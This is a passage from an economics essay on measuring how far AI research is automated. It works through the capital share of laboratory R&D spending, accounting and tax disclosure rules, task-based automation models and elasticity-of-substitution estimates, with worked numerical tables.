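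In the amended filing, according to Rijo, Anthropic also warned investors that its research may soon meet the company's own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The $9.9 billion presumably includes the cost of running the models that do this research, along with the cost of experiments and of answering customers.

### What suppliers disclose

Suppliers' accounts provide a partial check on a laboratory's computing bill. SpaceX's prospectus includes an agreement to provide Anthropic with computing at two groups of data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, equivalent to 38 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter computing expense. Larger deals, such as Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon, can be harder to find because they are part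 of much bigger totals in the suppliers' filings.

Even a complete set of suppliers' accounts would show only how much customers spent on computing. A supplier knows how much capacity it rented out but has no reason to record whether the customer used it for research.

SpaceX is also difficult to analyse as an AI developer in its own right, because it builds rockets and satellites too. Any R&D total for the whole company mixes spending on engines with spending on AI models, so calculating the capital share of its AI R&D would require separate figures for the AI business. SpaceX would also have to divide its data centres' depreciation between the capacity it rents to Anthropic, which is a product, and similar capacity it uses to develop its own models, which is research equipment.

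### Two ways of sorting the same costs

Outsiders have difficulty calculating the capital share because it requires companies to sort their costs by both purpose and type, though Chan and colleagues call separating computing from labour costs straightforward accounting. American accounting rules define R&D by purpose, so a company's R&D expense can combine pay, materials, rented computing, depreciation and a share of overheads in one number. Other expenses, such as Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure", are sorted by type and cover several purposes.

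Suppose the laboratory with the 1,000 research budget also serves customers:

| | Research | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Computing | 660 | 440 | 1,100 |
| Other costs | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 1,650 |

The capital share is 66 per cent, but calculating it requires one figure from inside the table, the 660 for research computing. If the laboratory published only the totals in the last row and the last column, research computing could be anywhere from 450, if all staff and other costs were for research, to 1,000, if none were. The capital share could then be anywhere from 45 to 100 per cent.

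If the laboratory also published its research pay of 250, the possible range would narrow to between 60 and 75 per cent. Two existing sets of American rules require companies to work out something close to that missing number:

| Record | Research pay | Rented computing for research | Owned computing for research | Who sees the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tax credit | Separate, as taxable wages | Separate | Not counted | Tax authority |
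| New rule on expenses | Separate if the company reports an R&D expense | Mixed with other costs | Mixed with other depreciation | Public |

### The research tax credit

The United States gives companies a tax credit based on certain research costs: wages, supplies, payments to others for the use of computers, and usually 65 per cent of payments for contract research. The tax form has a separate line for each. A company that rents its chips and claims the credit already has to separate research pay from research computing and be ready to defend the figures in an audit, which strongly supports Chan and colleagues.

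In the example, the laboratory's 1,000 includes 250 for staff, 600 for rented computing and 50 for data labellers. If everything qualified and the labelling counted as contract research, the credit would cover all the staff and computing spending and 32.5 of the 50 for labelling. Computing would then be 68 per cent of the covered spending, close to the true capital share of 66 per cent.

The match depends on the laboratory renting its chips, because the credit excludes equipment that a company can depreciate. If the laboratory bought all its chips and ran the same experiments, computing's share in the tax records would fall from 68 per cent to zero. Anthropic's plan to buy some of its chips would lower computing's share in its own records.

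Tax law generally counts a stock award as wages when the employee receives the shares, at their value that day, while company accounts use the value at grant. Suppose 100 of the laboratory's 250 in pay was shares that tripled in value before employees received them. Wages counted for the tax credit would then be 450, and computing's share would be 55 per cent instead of 68 per cent.

The research tax credit leaves out other costs that belong in a full measure of R&D spending. It covers only research done in the United States and excludes general overheads and most employee benefits, such as health insurance. A separate deduction for research costs includes depreciation on research equipment, which the credit does not, so the same tax return can use two different totals for research.

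Tax returns are confidential, so investors and outside researchers can't look them up. If the law allowed it, a government could use them as a starting point for the confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend.

### The new rule on breaking down expenses

The second set of rules will produce public figures. In 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets American accounting standards, issued a standard that requires listed companies to break down their main expenses in the notes to their accounts. It applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, so most companies will publish their first annual breakdowns in early 2028.

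A company has to show how much of each main expense consists of employee pay (including stock awards), depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and purchases of inventory. If the company reports an R&D expense, outsiders will therefore learn what it spends on its own research staff, a figure missing from Epoch AI's table.

Rented computing has no category of its own, so it goes into the remainder, which the company only has to describe in words. Leaving aside the return on its hardware, the laboratory would report R&D of 1,000, made up of 250 for pay, 60 for depreciation and 690 for the remainder. A reader would know that the laboratory's own staff accounted for 25 per cent and that computing could not exceed 75 per cent, but could not separate the 600 of rented computing from the data labellers and other costs in the 690.

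The rule also lets companies keep their existing expense categories. If a company reports computing for research and for customers as one expense, the notes will show how much of that expense is pay and how much is depreciation, but not how much of the computing was for research. Two laboratories with identical costs could both follow the rule, but only one that reports R&D as a separate expense would disclose its research pay.

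A company could remove most of these obstacles by publishing one extra table with research pay, stock awards, rented computing and depreciation on research hardware. It would already have most of the data. Chan and colleagues are therefore right that the measure is feasible for companies, but outsiders can't yet calculate it from required disclosures.

### The missing figure for internal inference

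None of these records separates computing for experiments from computing for internal inference, because accountants and tax inspectors treat an hour on a rented chip as the same kind of cost in both cases.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on each input to AI research. They found estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories had been growing two- to threefold a year, though these covered all employees, not only researchers. They also found the estimates of how R&D computing divides between final runs and everything else. They listed inference's share of R&D spending as "No data available". They count the division of R&D spending between people, data, experiments and inference among the biggest unknowns, and ask companies to publish their inference spending over time and by type of work.

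If final training runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $142 million of R&D computing, the other $110 million went on everything else, including small experiments, generating training data, models that the company never released and any AI agents that worked on its research. Experiments probably took most of it. But the published figures don't show how much went on internal inference, which could have been anywhere from zero to 58 per cent of MiniMax's combined spending on R&D computing and staff.

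OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase in computing for internal coding but gave no starting level, so the amount can't be calculated from its report. Developers would have to work it out from logs of what each chip was doing, like those Dean and Larsen describe.

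## Whether a rising capital share shows automation

Suppose a developer did keep such logs and published its capital share every year, and the share rose from 66 to 70 per cent. Automation could have caused the rise, but Chan and colleagues list three other possible causes: more spending on training runs, a change in the price of computing, or waste of some of the computing the company paid for. Changes in researchers' pay can also move the share, because pay is part of total spending.

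Larger training runs, higher computing prices or waste could each explain the whole rise in the capital share. The table starts from the laboratory with a research budget of 1,000, which spends 660 on computing, 250 on staff and 90 on everything else.

| What changes | Computing | Total spending | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 660 | 1,000 | 66% |
| Final training runs cost three times as much | 780 | 1,120 | 70% |
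| Computing prices rise by 20% | 792 | 1,132 | 70% |
| Failed or pointless jobs use another 130 of computing | 790 | 1,130 | 70% |
| Agents replace a fifth of the staff, for 30 of extra inference | 690 | 980 | 70% |
| The same, but the remaining staff's pay rises by half | 690 | 1,080 | 64% |

In the last row, the laboratory has automated a fifth of its staff's work, but its capital share has fallen because pay has risen. Pay could well rise like this if each remaining researcher directs several agents and rival companies want to hire people who can do that. A fall in pay, or in the recorded value of share awards, would raise the capital share without any automation.

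The row on prices assumes that the laboratory buys as much computing as before. In practice it would probably buy less when computing is expensive and rely more on its researchers. Whether spending on computing then rises or falls relative to researchers' pay depends on how easily computing and researchers can replace each other.

### Automation as a list of tasks

Economists often describe automation as machines taking over tasks one at a time. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use such a model mainly for whole economies, but also for research, where the tasks include analysing data, ordering supplies and running experiments. When a task becomes automatable, one unit of capital can do the work of one unit of labour. The split of spending between capital and labour then depends on:

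- b, the fraction of tasks that machines do;
- K/L, the amount of capital for each unit of labour;
- s, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another.

If s is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, and extra coding is useless without extra checking. If s is above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for a shortage of one by doing more of the other. The formula is

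capital's share ÷ labour's share = (b / (1 − b))^(1/s) × (K / L)^((s − 1)/s)

When s is 0.5, this becomes (b / (1 − b))² × L/K. The table shows a laboratory that starts with twice as much capital as labour, both measured by the work they can do.

| Stage | Tasks that machines do | K/L | Capital's share if s = 0.5 | If s = 1 | If s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2 | 33% | 50% | 59% |
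| Machines take over more tasks | 60% | 2 | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| Computing gets cheaper and capital quadruples | 60% | 8 | 22% | 60% | 78% |
| Machines take over still more tasks | 80% | 8 | 67% | 80% | 85% |

Capital's share equals the automated fraction of tasks only when s is exactly 1. Reading a capital share of 60 per cent as 60 per cent automation therefore assumes that s is 1.

With s at 0.5, the share falls from 53 to 22 per cent at the third stage, although machines do as many tasks as before and more than at the start. Machine tasks now get four times as much work, while human tasks get no more. Because research needs both, extra machine work quickly loses value, and its price relative to human work falls to a sixteenth of its previous level. Spending on machine work relative to human work therefore falls to a quarter. Research output is still 83 per cent higher than at the start.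 Aghion and colleagues connect this with Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of industries with fast productivity growth to shrink as a share of the economy.

When s is 2, capital's share rises at every stage, including the third, when machines take over no new tasks. As computing gets cheaper, its use grows so much that total spending on it rises. A rising share would then be a poor sign of automation, because it would appear even if the division of tasks stayed the same.

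Aghion and colleagues treat s below 1 as the natural case for research. If s were above 1, people would not be essential to research, and piling up capital could produce explosive growth without new automation.

### Applying the model to AI research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same model to AI laboratories. Capital (K) here means only the computing that runs AI models doing research, measured by how many human researchers' work it can do. The relevant share is therefore inference spending divided by total spending on staff and inference. This was 32 per cent in the ledger, compared with 66 per cent for all computing. K can also quadruple without any new chips if AI models come to need a quarter of the computing for the same work.

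A shortage of computing can limit automation in this model. Once machines do a fraction K/(K + L) of the tasks, spreading the machines over more tasks would leave too little machine work on each. People therefore do some tasks that AI could do, and capital's share stays at K/(K + L), which is 67 per cent when there is twice as much capital as labour. A laboratory whose AI could do every research task might still spend a third of this money on people because it lacked the computing to run enough copies of the AI.

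Tadepalli uses the model to ask when AI research would accelerate without more chips or staff. AI systems would have to become able to do more tasks and more efficient at the tasks they already do, each at a sufficient rate. With s below 1, these two kinds of progress push capital's share in opposite directions, so a flat share could mean that both are advancing quickly or that neither is advancing.

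Automation affects the share most when machines still do very little. Suppose b rose from 1 to 26 per cent, as did Anthropic's figure for work that AI completed with only high-level supervision. With s at 0.5, the ratio of inference spending to pay would rise about 1,200-fold if machine work per researcher (K/L) stayed the same. K/L would have to grow by the same factor to offset this. If b rose from 60 to 70 per cent, a 2.4-fold increase in K/L would be enough. A rising share is therefore better evidence of automation in a laboratory that has just begun to use agents than in one that already relies on them.

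In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model a firm that hands a task to a machine when the machine's cost falls to that of a person. Spending then moves from pay to capital, but the firm gains nothing at first. The gains come later, as the machine improves much faster than the person would have, and with s below 1 those improvements shrink the machine's share of spending. A laboratory's capital share could therefore rise when agents take over debugging and then gradually fall as the agents get cheaper, even though people never take the work back.

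Jones and Tonetti also simulate three futures for the American economy. In the first, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent. In the second, it stays constant. In the third, a small set of tasks always needs people, and labour's share rises to 100 per cent because those tasks end up absorbing all the spending. Output per person looks much the same in all three for the next 75 years. The numbers are preliminary and rest on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks each industry has automated. The rise in labour's share in the third future, however, follows from the model itself, as long as s is below 1 and machines keep improving faster than people.

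### What happened with industrial robots

Capital's share of American income was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, although machines kept taking over work. Aghion and colleagues show how that could happen. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year until they do almost all of them, yet capital's share levels off at around a third.

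Robots allow a more direct test because statisticians can count them. Aghion and colleagues found little correlation between growth in an American industry's robots and the change in its capital share between 2004 and 2014. They cite a study by Graetz and Michaels of robots in several countries from 1993 to 2007, which also found no systematic relationship.

Carmakers installed more than 56 per cent of new industrial robots in 2014, so automation should be easiest to see in car manufacturing. In transport equipment, the industry group that includes cars, capital's share had risen over recent decades in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but had fallen since 1995 in Italy and the United Kingdom. By 2014 it was above 50 per cent in the United States and around 20 per cent in the United Kingdom.

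Robots may have affected capital's share even though this evidence doesn't show it. They were a small part of most industries' capital, and market power, trade unions and the growth of very profitable firms also affected the share. AI laboratories spend far more of their budgets on computing than typical manufacturers spent on robots, so automation could have a larger effect on a laboratory's capital share, as could larger training runs and changes in chip prices.

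### How easily computing replaces researchers

Only one study has tried to use AI companies' own choices to measure how easily research computing, meaning mostly experiments, can replace people's thinking. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024, with 27 company-year observations in total.

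The method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of people and computing for the research it wants to do. If pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, computing per employee should rise by s per cent, where s is now the elasticity between computing and labour. Whitfill and Wu estimated s in two ways. The baseline treats a unit of computing as equally useful in any year. The "frontier experiments" version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, so each experiment takes more computing as models grow.

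| Data used | Baseline | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All observations, with computing priced differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity below zero is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Computing seems to replace people easily in the baseline but seems unable to replace them at all in the other version.

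The effect of cheaper computing on the capital share depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. If a laboratory spends equally on computing and pay, and the price of computing halves relative to pay, computing's share of the two would rise to 75 per cent with an elasticity of 2.58, but fall to 48 per cent with 0.89 and to 33 per cent with zero, all without any change in automation. In the frontier version, though, larger models raise the need for experimental computing. If training runs also quadrupled in size, computing's share in the zero-elasticity case would be 67 per cent rather than 33 per cent.

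The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Headcounts include all staff, Whitfill and Wu estimated much of the pay from job postings and similar sources, and they guessed which chips some companies were using. They call the estimate with repriced computing qualitatively similar to the baseline, but the two fall on opposite sides of 1. The standard error is about 0.1, so the estimate is close to 1, the value at which prices have no effect on the capital share.

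Research computing was the hardest figure to find. Whitfill and Wu used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a very different ratio, because it puts final training runs at only about a tenth of R&D computing. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant over time.

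The assumption that research computing is one third of training computing nearly determines the frontier result. The frontier version of the equation uses training computing to explain research computing per employee, so once it accounts for training computing, little is left to explain except headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they are in effect assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, and that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

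The high baseline estimate of 2.58 could also partly reflect laboratories finding new uses for computing. Jones and Tonetti point out that cheaper capital leads firms to automate more tasks, so the elasticity between capital and labour in the data can differ from the elasticity between tasks. AI agents are unlikely to explain the high estimate, because leaving out 2024 raises it only slightly, to 2.64.

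Later work has not settled the matter. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described the findings as inconclusive. A month later Tadepalli used an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83, taken mainly from a model of automation across the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour generally. None of these numbers is based on observing AI laboratories. The older finding that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models covers only one point in time, so it can't show how the split between people and machines responds to prices.

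In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the elasticity exactly would remove only 2 per cent of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate by itself. But the elasticity is essential for interpreting the capital share, because it determines whether the share rises or falls when computing gets cheaper.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and experimental computing and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers might not be precise enough. For a laboratory that spends equally on the two, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and 47 per cent if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers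 would work better, since effort would be 1.8 times as high with the lower elasticity and 4.6 times as high with the higher one.

### When a cost share measures a contribution

Using cost shares as weights for research effort assumes that an input's share of cost equals its contribution to output. Cunningham and colleagues derive this from a condition that holds when a laboratory gets the most research for its money:

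price of an input = m × extra research from one more unit of it

with the same m for every input. Multiplying both sides by the quantity of the input and dividing by total spending gives

cost share = (extra research per unit × quantity) ÷ (the same product summed over all inputs)

If doubling every input doubles research effort, that sum equals total research effort, and each input's share of costs equals its contribution to research effort. Staff account for 25 per cent of spending in the ledger, so 10 per cent more staff would raise research effort by about 2.5 per cent.

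Capital's share reflects how much a small increase in machine work would add to research, which can differ from the proportion of tasks that machines do. At the third stage of the task model with s at 0.5, capital's share is 22 per cent, although machines do 60 per cent of the tasks. Another 10 per cent of machine work would add only about 2 per cent to research because the human tasks limit it, but removing the machines altogether would severely damage research.

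The reasoning also needs a laboratory that can buy as much of each input as it likes at a price it doesn't affect, and can change its purchases quickly. AI companies may not meet these conditions:

- **Shortages.** If chips were so scarce that another unit of computing was worth twice its price to the laboratory in the ledger, computing's contribution would be 80 per cent, not 66.
- **Long commitments.** A laboratory that signed multi-year contracts in the hope of faster growth may have more chips than its researchers can use well, and computing's share would then be too high.
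- **Large orders.** A very large buyer can push up the price of everything it buys. If 1 per cent more computing raised the price by 0.2 per cent, the contribution would be 70 per cent.
- **Spare capacity.** If research agents run on chips that customers leave idle at night, a ledger that charges the agents the full cost of the chips overstates what more inference would add.

Whitfill and Wu note that the market for AI chips, which Nvidia dominates, isn't competitive, so rental prices are a less certain guide to the cost of owning chips. But a laboratory that pays a high price still weighs it against what the chips add, so the chips' share of costs can remain an accurate measure of their contribution. Nvidia's dominance does affect who receives the money, since part of the computing cost in the accounts is Nvidia's profit.

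### Using the share with other records

Computing's share of research costs is still a sensible weight for measuring the growth of research effort, because the weight should reflect how much extra computing would add, regardless of how many tasks machines do.

A trend within one company is also more informative than a comparison between companies, because the company can keep its definitions fixed. It can value share awards the same way each year, leave out final training runs and restate computing at last year's prices. In the earlier example of a 20 per cent price rise, restating the 792 as 660 would bring the share back to 66 per cent. Restating prices helps less when computing becomes cheaper and the company buys more of it, because the extra computing could be for agents or for experiments.

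In principle, a company could work backwards from its spending to the fraction of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti mention that B. Jones and Liu did something similar for American industries. Rearranging the formula gives

b / (1 − b) = (capital's share ÷ labour's share)^s × (K / L)^(1 − s)

For a laboratory with a capital share of 22 per cent and eight times as much capital as labour, the estimated share of tasks automated is 60 per cent if s is 0.5. But across Tadepalli's range for s, the estimate runs from 33 to 89 per cent. The company would also need to know K, the amount of human work that its AI systems could do, which is about as hard to measure as automation itself.

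It is more practical to read the capital share beside records of how the company uses its computing and how its researchers spend their time. For the time records, Chan and colleagues propose tracking software with categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI-generated work. The likely patterns, with s below 1, are:

| Cause | Capital share | Internal inference's share of computing | Researchers' time |
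|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| Dearer computing, with the same use | Rises | No change | No change |
| Higher pay | Falls | No change | No change |
| Agents take over more tasks | Usually rises | Rises | Moves from coding to directing and checking agents |
| Agents do the same tasks with less computing | Falls | Falls | Little change |

Several of these causes move the capital share in the same direction, but most can be distinguished by using all three records together. Waste is harder to identify, because agents running pointlessly overnight would raise inference's share just as useful ones would. Time records also have limitations. The software would miss a researcher thinking about a problem on the way home, staff might object to the monitoring, and a change in the company's priorities could alter how they spend their time without any automation.

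A company could instead list its research tasks and rate how far each is automated, which comes closest to measuring b directly. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has done this for 378 categories of its model R&D, weighting each by the staff time spent on it. It has published only the totals. If the weights follow current staff time, a task counts for less once agents take it over, so the total understates automation.

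Task ratings can also miss a change that would show up in the capital share. Chan and colleagues warn that research could be almost fully automated and still be held up by one human activity, such as setting its overall direction, and that automating this last activity might barely change their metrics. In the task model, suppose s is 0.5 and a laboratory has a thousand times as much machine work as human work. If machines go from doing 95 per cent of the tasks to 99 per cent, a task count rises by only four percentage points, but research output triples. Capital's share of spending on staff and inference rises from 27 to 91 per cent, because most of the spending had gone to the few tasks that only people could do.
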